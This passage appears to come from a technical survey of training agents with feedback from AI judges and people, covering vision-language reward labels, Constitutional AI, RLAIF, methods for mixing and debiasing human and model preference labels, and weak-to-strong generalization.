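| Ranking split into pairs | 3 | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Ranking split into pairs | 4 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Ranking split into pairs | 5 | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Single pairs, one query each | 2 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| RL-VLM-F, two queries per pair | 2 | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Reference | none | 86 | 100 | 88 |

No method was best on all three tasks, and the standard errors were as large as 22 percentage points. Whole and split rankings differed most on Button Press (26% against 7%), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On Door Close and Button Press, every method with a vision-language judge fell far short of the reference, and changing the question format did little to close that gap.

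Ranking can save queries, but results can vary widely between runs. With one ranking of three images per round instead of four, the judge answered 182 queries during training, compared with 1,456 for RL-VLM-F. Success on Drawer Open averaged 49%, but individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%.

A judge may also lack the knowledge to label observations well. In the 2024 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, students learning to sweep an object into a hole succeeded only 15% of the time with labels from PaliGemma, a small vision-language model. Training PaliGemma on about 100 captioned images of the task significantly improved the students' results.

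### Limiting the harm of wrong labels

If the learned reward is the student's only goal, consistent errors in the labels change what it tries to do. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used the labels only as hints. The student still receives a true reward for success, and the reward model supplies a potential, Φ, which estimates how promising each state is. Each step then earns an extra

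F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount. The student gains reward for moving to a state that looks better and loses it for moving to one that looks worse. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential at the end counts as zero, the discounted total of all the extras is −Φ(first state), whatever the student did in between. Every policy receives the same adjustment from a given start, so the best policy stays the same.

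For example, suppose γ = 1, the starting potential is 0.2, and the judge wrongly gives a dead end a potential of 0.7. Entering the dead end earns a shaping reward of 0.5, but ending the episode there subtracts 0.7, for a total of −0.2. The shaping rewards on a direct route to the goal also total −0.2, and only that route earns the reward for success. The mistake may lead the student to waste time on the dead end, but it can't make staying there the best policy.

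Müller and Kudenko could therefore use smaller models as judges, with Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for a simulated kitchen. They checked both on 10,000 comparisons per task. A judge that always chose the option in the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Judge | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Button press | Ovis2 | 59.4% |
| Window open | Ovis2 | 54.7% |
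| Door open | Ovis2 | 48.5% |
| Drawer open | Ovis2 | 47.7% |
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% |
| Top burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% |
| Light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% |

Ovis2 chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whichever image that was. The program puts the images in random order, so the errors from this bias favour good and bad states about equally and partly cancel out.

With these labels as hints, students learned faster than with the success reward alone on the five tasks where the labels were more accurate than chance. On button press, they also learned faster than with a detailed reward written by people. On the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance, the hints helped slightly. Adding RL-VLM-F's reward directly to the success reward helped about as much as the hints on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on button press, top burner and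 light switch.

In a further test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the judge with a script that gave wrong labels at a chosen rate. Learning was faster when at least 60% of the labels were correct. With every label reversed, students did worse at first but still learned the task.

The mathematical guarantee covers which policy is best but doesn't ensure that the student will find it in time. Many students trained with only the success reward never reached the goal, so they had no reward to learn from. The method also requires someone to define success in advance. It can safely use a weak judge because the judge only helps the student learn how to reach the goal and doesn't define it.

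### Two stages of Constitutional AI

When the student is a language model, its behaviour is a written response, and a judge compares two responses to the same request. Training a chatbot on human preferences typically took tens of thousands of labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels about harm with roughly ten written principles, called a constitution.

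The researchers started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful. This model would also help with harmful requests. In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers. For example, its first answer might suggest an app for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. When prompted to say what is harmful about this answer, the model replies that it invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then rewrites the answer as a refusal with an explanation. The process can repeat several times, each time with a principle drawn at random. The researchers then trained a model to produce the final versions directly.

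In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a judge model chooses the one that better fits a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the student already gives reasonable answers, so it needs less trial and error during reinforcement learning.

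Human evaluators found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels about harm. This result partly reflects a change in instructions. The people who supplied the earlier labels had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, but the researchers told the new evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This favoured an assistant trained to explain its refusals.

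### AI and human feedback compared

Bai and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results do not show whether AI labels are as good as human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training students on the same pairs of texts with either human or AI labels. The students were small versions of Google's PaLM 2, and the largest version usually provided the AI labels.

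The judge first writes an explanation of which text is better. A program then reads the probabilities that the judge will answer "1" or "2". To reduce bias towards one position, the program runs the judge twice, swapping the order of the texts, and averages the results. If the judge gives a summary a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 60%.

Human evaluators then ranked the students' responses. The table shows how often they preferred the first model in each comparison. "Starting model" means the student before reinforcement learning.

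| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Judge the same size as the student, against starting model | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scoring against starting model | 74% | 66% |
| Direct scoring against same-size judge | 60% | not tested |

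The results of training with AI and human feedback were statistically indistinguishable on both tasks. In a third task, harmless dialogue, evaluators rated as harmless 88% of responses from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the starting model. Training made responses longer, which can influence evaluators, but the improvement in the first two tasks remained after the researchers corrected for length. On another dataset, neither kind of feedback produced a meaningful improvement after this correction.

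Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. For summaries, the largest model agreed with human labels 78% of the time, while people agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison probably favors the model, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeler was confident.

The smallest judge, which was the same size as the student, agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Even so, evaluators preferred its students to the starting model in 68% of cases, compared with 71% for the largest judge's students, and the difference was not significant. A reward model learns from many labels, so some of the judge's random errors probably cancelled out.

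Direct scoring needs no preference labels or reward model. The judge rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the program averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge assigns a probability of 20% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the average is 7.1. The program rescales the average to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

In these experiments, scoring responses directly with the small judge worked better than training a reward model on that judge's preferences. Lee and colleagues suggest this is partly because a reward model becomes outdated as the student's responses change. However, direct scoring requires running the judge on every response during training. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were identical, so the student improved by learning from the judgements of its own initial version.

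This seems to conflict with the results from NetHack and robotics, where preferences worked better than scores. The type of task may explain much of the difference. Direct scores had also worked nearly as well as preferences on web tasks, where the observations and actions resemble ordinary language. Averaging over all ten possible scores also gives a finer signal than a single score.

### What people still supplied

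Constitutional AI reduced the human contribution on harm to a few sentences, so each sentence is important. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research and thought a wider group should revise them. They still used human labels for helpfulness. Llama 2, the judge in Motif, had itself been trained on human preferences.

In robotics, people had to make the task clear to the judge. Müller and Kudenko rewrote two of their three kitchen descriptions, for instance to explain that the light switch was on a panel above the stove. Katkuri and colleagues tried various camera positions and made the robot transparent in the images so it would not block the view.

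People also decided whether training had worked, by ranking the chatbots' answers and writing the simulators' tests for success. Such tests can miss what a person would notice. In the Oracle task, the success rate looked like a breakthrough until Klissarov and colleagues examined how the students were playing. Lee and colleagues recommended treating preferences from carefully trained human experts as the gold standard when training models for use in medicine, law or employment.

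## Mixing human and agent preferences

Mixed preference data combines preference labels from people and agents in one training set. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, so a project with a small budget for human labels can still afford a very large number of AI labels. The difficulty is combining the two without losing the information in the human labels.

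Simply pooling human and agent labels lets the cheaper source dominate, because it usually supplies more of them. Suppose an old and a new chatbot answer the same 10,000 questions. People would prefer the new chatbot's answers 60% of the time, but a language model prefers them 70% of the time because they are longer. If the researchers add 500 human labels to the model's 10,000, the pooled figure is 69.5%, barely different from the model's figure alone.

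Researchers have tried three better designs:

- Routing sends each item to whichever source is likely to give the more useful label.
- Correction has a model label everything, then uses a few human labels to find or offset its errors.
- Weighting keeps the labels from every source but gives more influence to the more reliable ones.

Early models of the human judge, such as the one by Zhan and colleagues, used agent labels to extend a small set of human labels. Most newer methods also use the human labels to check the agent.

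### Sending each item to a person or a model

Nobody knows in advance which source will label a particular item better. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, got around this with a hybrid preference router, HyPER, which predicts how well a whole mixture of labels will work. They first built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 items. Each item has a prompt, two answers, and labels from both people and GPT-4. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a shorter account of the project, explains the procedure:

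1. The researchers make different mixtures of the dataset, using the human label for some items and GPT-4's label for the rest.
2. They train a reward model on each mixture and score it on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.
3. They fit a formula, the performance prediction model, that predicts this score from the kinds of items that people labelled. For example, it takes into account how many had long prompts, or two very similar answers.
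4. A program simulates many new mixtures and picks the one with the highest predicted score, without training a reward model on each.

The formula is a quadratic regression, so the predicted score can rise and then fall as people label more items of one kind. In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 moderately complex prompts, and the formula predicts a score of 75 + 0.02n − 0.00002n² when people label n of them. The predicted score is 75 if people label none or all of the prompts, and 80 if they label half. Human labels can lower the score because people make mistakes too, especially on material outside their expertise.

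On RewardBench, reward models trained on HyPER's mixtures did 7% to 13% better than those trained on only human or only model labels. For the MultiPref dataset, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat one with only human labels. Miranda and colleagues found similar patterns in three other datasets. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several answers on other tests, the gain was only 2% to 3%.

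Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that a model can handle the simple prompts, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for a model.

These results depend on what RewardBench measures, because HyPER defines a good mixture as one that scores well on it. The division of work also depends on the abilities of GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and a stronger judge might not need human help with the same prompts. HyPER reduces the need for human labels only after its formula has been fitted, which took human and model labels for every item in MultiPref.

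In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Wu and Zhang (2026) study how to divide a fixed budget between correct answers written by people and human preferences between AI outputs. Their method chooses the division that minimizes the variance of the final estimate.

### Finding the labels a model got wrong

If a model has already labelled everything, people can concentrate on the labels that are probably wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, uses a reward model to look for these labels.

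GPT-4o first labels all the pairs of answers, and a reward model trains on its labels. The margin for each pair is the reward of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the reward of the one it rejected. A large positive margin means the label fits the general pattern of the data. A negative margin means the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, even though it trained on the opposite label. Such a label may be a mistake, or the pair may be unusual.

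The program sorts the pairs by margin and finds two points where the margin changes sharply. If the first is at a margin of 3, labels with margins above 3 are probably right, so the program keeps them. By symmetry, labels with margins below −3 are probably wrong, so the program reverses them automatically. People first check the pairs just above −3, because those labels are often wrong but reversing them all would be risky.

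A new reward model then trains on a cleaner dataset of the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and the model-labelled pairs with the larger margins. The process runs for several rounds on a quarter of the data, and the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies and 93,000 pairs of summaries. Human labels for 6% of the chatbot pairs (about 9,700) raised the reward model's accuracy on new pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. Human labels for 7% of the summary pairs (about 6,500) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Per human label, the chatbot gain was 15.9 times as large as when people labelled random pairs, and the summary gain was 5.3 times as large.

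They then trained a small language model on each set of labels. The table shows how often another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the small model's answers after this training to its answers before.

| Source of labels | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

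In this experiment, the program looked up "human" labels in existing datasets instead of asking people for new ones. Xu and colleagues had already changed many of these labels. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels.

They did this because the original labels contain many errors and the reversed versions trained better models. With the original chatbot labels, the figure in the last row would have been 51.0%. But the procedure removed many cases where people depart from a pattern that a reward model can learn, which are the hardest cases for RLTHF. It also required a human label for every pair. The 6% and 7% therefore show how few corrections the method needs when they are unusually consistent. A project with ordinary labellers might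 need more.

How the human labels were used mattered as much as how many there were. In a test with a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, as the first judge, accuracy on chatbot replies started at 75.0%. After five rounds, it was 87.7% with the full method and 75.7% with no human labels. It was 75.8% when people labelled as many pairs as in the full method but the program neither repeated their labels nor left out doubtful model labels. Repeating the human labels eight times worked less well than repeating them four times, probably because the reward model began to memorise them.

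Like a filter that keeps only confident labels, RLTHF can miss errors that the model makes consistently. If GPT-4o always favoured longer answers, the wrong labels would have large positive margins. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the large-margin pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 pairs for the chatbot replies. This check would show if GPT-4o had misinterpreted the task, but it could easily miss a bias that affects one pair in fifty.

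### Uncertain pairs in robot control

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to simulated robot arms. Its system, ROVED, uses both a judge that takes little compute and an oracle, a judge whose answers the program treats as correct.

The faster judge is a vision-language embedding model, which turns an image and a sentence into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. For the goal "open the door", it adds up the similarity over all the images in each clip and selects the clip with the higher total. It takes less than 0.009 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for a large vision-language model. On its own, it was too inaccurate to train a successful robot.

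ROVED measures how far each agent-generated label disagrees with the reward model's prediction. When the label has a winner, the disagreement is the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln(the reward model's probability for the labelled winner).

The program keeps a pair's label if the loss is below a lower threshold, which changes during training. It reverses the label if the loss is above 6.9, which means the reward model gives the labelled winner less than one chance in a thousand. It treats the pairs in between as uncertain and sends some of them to the oracle.

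Suppose the lower threshold is 2. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a 90% chance, the disagreement is 0.1 and the label stays. At 5%, the disagreement is 3.0 and the pair may go to the oracle. At 0.05%, the disagreement is 7.6 and the program reverses the label.

The oracle's answers also improve the judge, through two small sets of extra layers that are added on top of it and trained on those answers. The layers that process images also learn to predict which action the robot took between consecutive images. Without this second task, students improved at first and then got worse, because the oracle's early answers were about clips of a robot that still performed badly, and were a poor guide to later behaviour.

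Ghosh and colleagues compared ROVED with PEBBLE, which sends every pair to the oracle, on eight tasks. On most of them, ROVED did as well with half as many queries. It needed 63.5% fewer queries for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When the judge that stands in for the oracle had already learned from a related task, ROVED needed 75% to 90% fewer. Sending random pairs to the oracle gave worse results than sending uncertain ones, but the results were still reasonable.

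There is no evidence that the oracle was human. Ghosh and colleagues write that it could be a person or a vision-language model, but they describe no human labellers. The only oracle they identify is Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and with it the saving was 50%. The oracle behind the 80% figure was probably a scripted judge, as is usual in experiments with PEBBLE. In that case, the training set contained labels from two agents and none from humans. The saving might be as large with human labellers, but they make more mistakes than a script, especially on the uncertain pairs that ROVED would send them.

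### Subtracting a model's bias

Both RLTHF and ROVED look for individual labels that are wrong. Another approach leaves the wrong labels in place and estimates their overall effect.

In the chatbot example, a model preferred the new chatbot's answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. Suppose people label a random 500 of these pairs. In this sample, the model prefers the new answer 340 times (68%) and people prefer it 290 times (58%). The model's rate is 10 points higher than people's, so the corrected figure for all the pairs is 70% − 10 points = 60%.

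The researchers could have ignored the model and reported 58%. But the model's own figure was 2 points lower in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain fewer pairs that favour the new chatbot. The correction allows for this. It is also more precise if the model usually agrees with people:

| Source of estimate | Pairs on which model and people disagree | Standard error |
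|---|---|---|
| People only | not relevant | 2.2 points |
| Model, corrected by people | 70 of 500 | 1.7 points |
| Model, corrected by people | 200 of 500 | 2.8 points |

In the last row, the corrected estimate is still 60% and still right on average. But the model's labels differ from people's so often that using its 10,000 labels makes the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone.

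The sample of pairs that people label has to be random, or the calculation has to account for how the researchers chose it. If people labelled only the hardest pairs, as in RLTHF, the model would look less reliable than it is, and the correction would be too large.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, turned this calculation into two training methods. The first builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO treats the trained model's own probabilities as a reward:

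reward of an answer = β × ln(probability now / probability before training)

where β is a constant. An answer that has become more likely therefore has a higher reward. These rewards take the place of a reward model's output in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO) changes the loss that training reduces:

corrected loss = loss on the model's labels − average of w × (loss with the model's label − loss with the human label)

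The average covers the pairs that have both labels. If the labels agree, the difference is zero, so only disagreements contribute. The weight w is needed when the human labels come from another project. It is higher for pairs of answers more typical of the current data than of the older data. If the first answer is twice as likely in the current data as in the older data, and the second is 1.5 times as likely, w is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

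The second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), trains the model without rewards. It estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's, corrects that estimate with the same subtraction as in the 70% example, and trains the model to raise the corrected figure. This requires new answers and new AI judgements throughout training.

Unlike DIPO, DDPO assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes human choices. Both methods assume that every relevant kind of answer has some chance of appearing in the human-labelled data, since a correction can't cover answers nobody has judged. They also assume that the AI judge and people disagree only to a limited degree. For DDPO, Xia and colleagues proved that the part of the error due to the small human sample shrinks with the square root of the disagreement rate. If the judge and people disagree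 on 16% of pairs, this part falls to about 40% of what it would otherwise be, the same reduction as from having six times as many human labels.

DIPO is less sensitive to a poor estimate of where the human-labelled answers came from. That error is multiplied by the AI judge's error, so two errors of 10% contribute only about 1%. Xia and colleagues also proved that no other standard estimator is more precise when there are many more AI labels than human ones. But the proof assumes that the estimates of human preference become accurate as the data grow, which is a strong assumption when the judge is biased.

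In most of the experiments, the "AI" labels were true labels with a random 40% reversed. The researchers then restored the true label for a fifth of the pairs. The table shows how often an evaluator preferred the trained model's output. For film reviews, the evaluator compared it with output from the model before this training, and for the other tasks, with answers from the dataset.

| Method | Task | Pooled labels | Corrected | All true labels |
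|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| DDPO | Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| DDPO | Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| DDPO | Dialogue, weak model as AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| DIPO | Positive film reviews | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| DIPO | Summaries | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| DIPO | Dialogue | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
| DIPO | Summaries, different model as AI judge | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

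DDPO came close to the results with all true labels, while DIPO usually closed less than half the gap. Sampled IPO, an older method that makes no correction, beat DIPO in four of seven comparisons, but the two aren't directly comparable because sampled IPO trains on fixed data. Giving the human labels extra weight improved DIPO in every test.

Only two rows of the table, DDPO's summaries and its first dialogue test, use labels from people. In the others, a language model stood in for the human. Random reversals are an easy kind of bias. If people prefer the right answer 90% of the time, reversing 40% of the labels lowers this to 58%, so most labels still favour that answer, whereas a judge that likes long answers can favour the wrong one. The corrections helped less in the two tests with real AI judges, which are more realistic.

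Xia and colleagues also didn't compare their methods with training on only the true labels, which made up a fifth of the total. As the chatbot example shows, adding labels from a judge that disagrees with people on 40% of pairs can make an estimate worse, even after correction. The experiments therefore show that correcting the cheap labels is better than pooling them, but not that using them is better than leaving them out.

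### When cheap labels help at all

*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza et al., 2025) studies when many labels from a cheap source, the proxy, reduce the number of expert labels a learner needs. In its example, a medical chatbot learns from a few judgements by an experienced doctor and many by a student doctor.

Two patients wake up every morning with a headache. The student doctor blames stress and recommends painkillers. The experienced doctor orders a blood test, because a headache after lying down could be serious. The student doctor is wrong about both patients, but has correctly recognised that they have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a proxy helps under four conditions:

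1. The proxy and the expert group cases in the same way. Two patients get the same advice from the student doctor exactly when they get the same advice from the expert.
2. Everything the expert might recommend is something the proxy recommends to someone, even if to the wrong patients.
3. A few numbers are enough to describe the range of advice. This is more plausible for medical advice than for every possible text.
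4. Cases that the proxy treats almost alike don't get very different treatment from the expert.

Under these conditions, the chatbot can learn from the student doctor how to group patients and how to phrase advice. It then needs expert labels only to learn which advice to give each group. A few of these labels can change "painkillers" to "blood test" for everyone with morning headaches. If the student doctor grouped morning headaches with ordinary ones, the first condition would fail, and no single piece of advice would be right for everyone in the group.

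The number of expert labels that guarantees a good result grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the student has to learn. If each dimension multiplied that number by ten, the guarantee would require 1,000 labels for three dimensions and 10 billion for ten. These figures are only illustrative because the proof compares upper bounds. The proof also assumes that the student has already learned everything it can from the proxy. The December 2024 version of the paper contains no experiments.

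The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy that fails one of them may still be useful. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the conditions to decide whom to recruit. Student doctors might meet them, but anonymous online workers with no medical training probably would not.

The theory also suggests a use for the Enduro judge that prefers overtaking. Its labels favor the wrong goal, but a reward model trained on them could learn to distinguish falling behind, keeping level and pulling ahead. People would then only have to indicate that keeping level is best. This would work only if training kept the two kinds of label separate, because the overtaking labels would otherwise outnumber and override the human ones.

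### Several imperfect judges

When several judges label the same pair, a program can weight each one by how often it is right. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time and each of several language models 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The person's choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and each model's choice of B multiplies them by 3/7. If two models disagree with the person, A still has a 62% probability of being the better answer. If three do, the probability falls to 41%, and the program should choose B.

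This calculation fails if the models share a bias. If all three always favour the longer answer, they provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability that A is better is 79%. Asking more models of the same kind then raises the calculated probability without providing more evidence.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, worked out how much several imperfect judges can help. In each of K episodes, the student performs the task once, and M judges compare its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the student's behaviour with some probability. Each real judge's probability may differ from the ideal judge's, and the differences for each judge add up to at most ω over all episodes.

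Regret is the student's total shortfall. If the best policy would beat the reference with a probability of 80% and the student's policy does so with a probability of 70%, that episode adds 0.1 to the regret. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming that the student already knows how its actions affect the environment, Shi and colleagues' method has a regret of at most

√(K/M) + ω

The first term comes from random variation in the labels, and more judges reduce it. The second comes from the judges' departures from the ideal, and more judges do not reduce it. For 10,000 episodes, the formula gives these values:

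| Number of judges | √(K/M) | Total if ω = 25 | Total if ω = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 125 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 50 | 75 | 1,050 |
| 16 | 25 | 50 | 1,025 |
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 1,010 |

With ω = 25, going from one judge to 16 removes most of the avoidable regret, and adding more judges helps little. But at this value, each judge can be off by at most a quarter of a percentage point on average. A judge that overstates a preference by 10 points every time, like the model in the chatbot example, has an ω of 1,000, and a hundred such judges are hardly better than one.

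Shi and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better than theirs in the worst case, and that naive pooling can do much worse. In their counterexample, a student that treats every label as unbiased becomes confident in a biased estimate and keeps acting on it. Its regret is about ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With ω = 25, this is 2,500, compared with 125 or less for their method.

Their method avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons the student is still very uncertain about, because a biased label does the most damage there. It gives all the judges' labels for the same comparison equal weight, so it doesn't learn which judges are more reliable. It also needs an estimate of ω, and the guarantee no longer holds if that estimate is too low. Shi and colleagues did not test the method in experiments.

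If the student must also learn how its environment works, the regret has another term that does not depend on the number of judges. Adding judges gives the student more opinions about each run, but no more runs from which to learn about the environment.

The theory assumes a single ideal judge and treats every departure from it as an error. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe human feedback as subjective and varied as well as noisy. Two people may prefer different answers because they want different things, in which case neither label needs correcting. Shi and colleagues leave this case to future work.

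## Why agent teachers are less reliable on complex tasks

Nearly every success so far has come from a game, simulator or benchmark that provides a score. In 2020, Da Silva and colleagues concluded that many inter-agent teaching methods worked only in restricted settings and were hard to extend to new ones. The usual explanation is that other tasks are more complex. Complexity can mean that a task has too many states to visit, that rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, that the teacher and student have different sensors or actions, or that no program can check whether the student succeeded.

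These difficulties don't always occur together.

| Task | Size | Delay before the result | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 400 states, 3 actions | About 150 steps | Yes |
| Go | Far too many positions to list | A whole game | Yes |
| StarCraft II | Far too many situations to list | Thousands of steps | Yes |
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | Unlimited possible steps | Until the proof is complete | Yes |
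| Choosing the better of two research proposals | One decision, two options | Months or years | No |

By size, the last task is the simplest in the table. It is also the one on which current models do worst.

The argument for replacing human teachers with agents on complex tasks depends on the assumptions that a competent agent teacher exists, that someone can tell when its help is useful, and that an agent judge can recognise behaviour that is better than its own.

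### Finding a competent teacher

Da Silva and colleagues assumed the teacher was competent. They expected inter-agent teaching to be most useful where good strategies already exist, as in medicine, which has written rules for treating patients and where a learner can't safely try treatments at random. On a new task, somebody has to train the teacher first. Inter-agent teaching, like kickstarting, is therefore useful mainly when an earlier agent is already available.

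A competent teacher may also be unable to pass on what it knows to a student with different sensors or motors. Da Silva and colleagues cite a proposal by Kono and colleagues to describe every robot's sensors and motors in a shared vocabulary, which people would have to build and maintain by hand. Da Silva and colleagues also found that most researchers assumed the student knew its teachers and could always reach them, and that no method allowed for lost or corrupted messages. Researchers had not yet solved how a student should find a new teacher and estimate how trustworthy it is.

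Language models have since solved part of the translation problem. Da Silva and colleagues had suggested natural language as a common channel, and in 2026 the ADVISD adviser trained with Gemini also helped Claude, without access to either model's internals. Methods for choosing a teacher have improved less. Mesto and Cruz's students still compared advisers by totals on different scales. CCKS checks whether teammates share a view of the situation, but only if they have had the same observations, so they presumably need the same kind of sensors.

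A model with high general ability can still fall short at a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

### Knowing when help is useful

A student can ask for advice when its confidence is low, or it can learn when to ask as a second task while it learns its main one. By 2020, learning when to ask had worked well only in simple tasks, and it was still unknown whether it could scale to a broad range of complex ones. Da Silva and colleagues warned that the extra task might slow learning overall. LeCTR and HMAT, which learned when and what to advise, were limited to two agents in small games.

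The advisers that Polezhaev's and Agrawal's teams trained in 2026 are the best evidence that learned teaching can scale beyond such games. But these advisers were language models that started with a lot of knowledge, and every attempt was scored at the end.

Polezhaev and colleagues' adviser learned by comparing the scores of 16 attempts at the same task, one for each comment it wrote. If each attempt takes five minutes and a program marks the result, the comparison takes 80 minutes of agent time. If each attempt takes a day and an expert needs an hour to mark the result, it takes 16 days of agent time and two working days of the expert's. Learning to teach therefore takes longer when attempts are slow to finish, and needs more expert time when no program can mark them, even if the task has few states.

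The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence on content, because in Shihab and colleagues' study, students that chose when to ask mostly did no better than students that asked at random moments.

A student also has to decide whether to trust the advice. Da Silva and colleagues knew of only one workable approach, comparing the teacher's confidence with the student's, and they suggested that teachers might also explain their advice. Guo and colleagues got explained advice to work in 2022, but only by telling the student which features were new to the teacher.

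### Judging behaviour better than one's own

Judging often takes less skill than acting. Someone who can't do a backflip can see whether a robot has landed one, and in 2024, language models could recognise progress in NetHack although they played it badly. In both cases, success was visible in what the judge was shown. But a judge that can't follow a long computer program can't tell whether it contains a subtle error.

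Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how far a less capable teacher can take a more capable student. They were interested in future AI systems whose behaviour people could not reliably evaluate, and used a small language model in place of the people. The small model labelled examples, and a much larger model trained on its labels. Researchers usually measure the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

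PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 68% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 8 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.4.

Burns and colleagues used weaker models from the GPT-4 family to teach stronger ones on language tasks, chess and reward modelling. The students consistently did better than their teachers but fell far short of their own full ability. When a GPT-2-level teacher labelled language tasks for GPT-4, adding a training term that rewarded confident answers brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. Burns and colleagues concluded that training from human feedback might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

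A student can beat its teacher because it learned most of what it needs during pretraining, and the labels mainly indicate which of its abilities to use. With enough training, however, it also learns the teacher's errors. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) showed that the student copies these errors, which limits its accuracy. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proved, within its mathematical framework, that training on weak labels does not lead to the correct answer even with unlimited data. Cleaning up the labels before training also fails. The paper proposes a third method with better guarantees, but it is impractical.

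On longer tasks, a student model can still outperform a weaker teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), larger models learned from a smaller model's attempts at text-based online shopping, household chores and science experiments. They consistently did better than the smaller model, and recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert attempts.

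A student trained on preference labels may also learn patterns specific to one dataset. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, had teacher models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters label pairs of answers for student models with 8 billion. They then tested the students on other datasets about the same quality, such as harmlessness, but with different prompts and labelling rules. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on and by only 0.52 points on another.

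Le and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising changes to the student's internal activity during training, so that the student kept more of its general knowledge. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still scored 2.61 points lower than its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

Their results also show a weakness of PGR, which can be misleadingly high when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5%. If a teacher scored 80.0% and the ceiling was 80.1%, a student that scored 81.5% would have a PGR of 1,500%.

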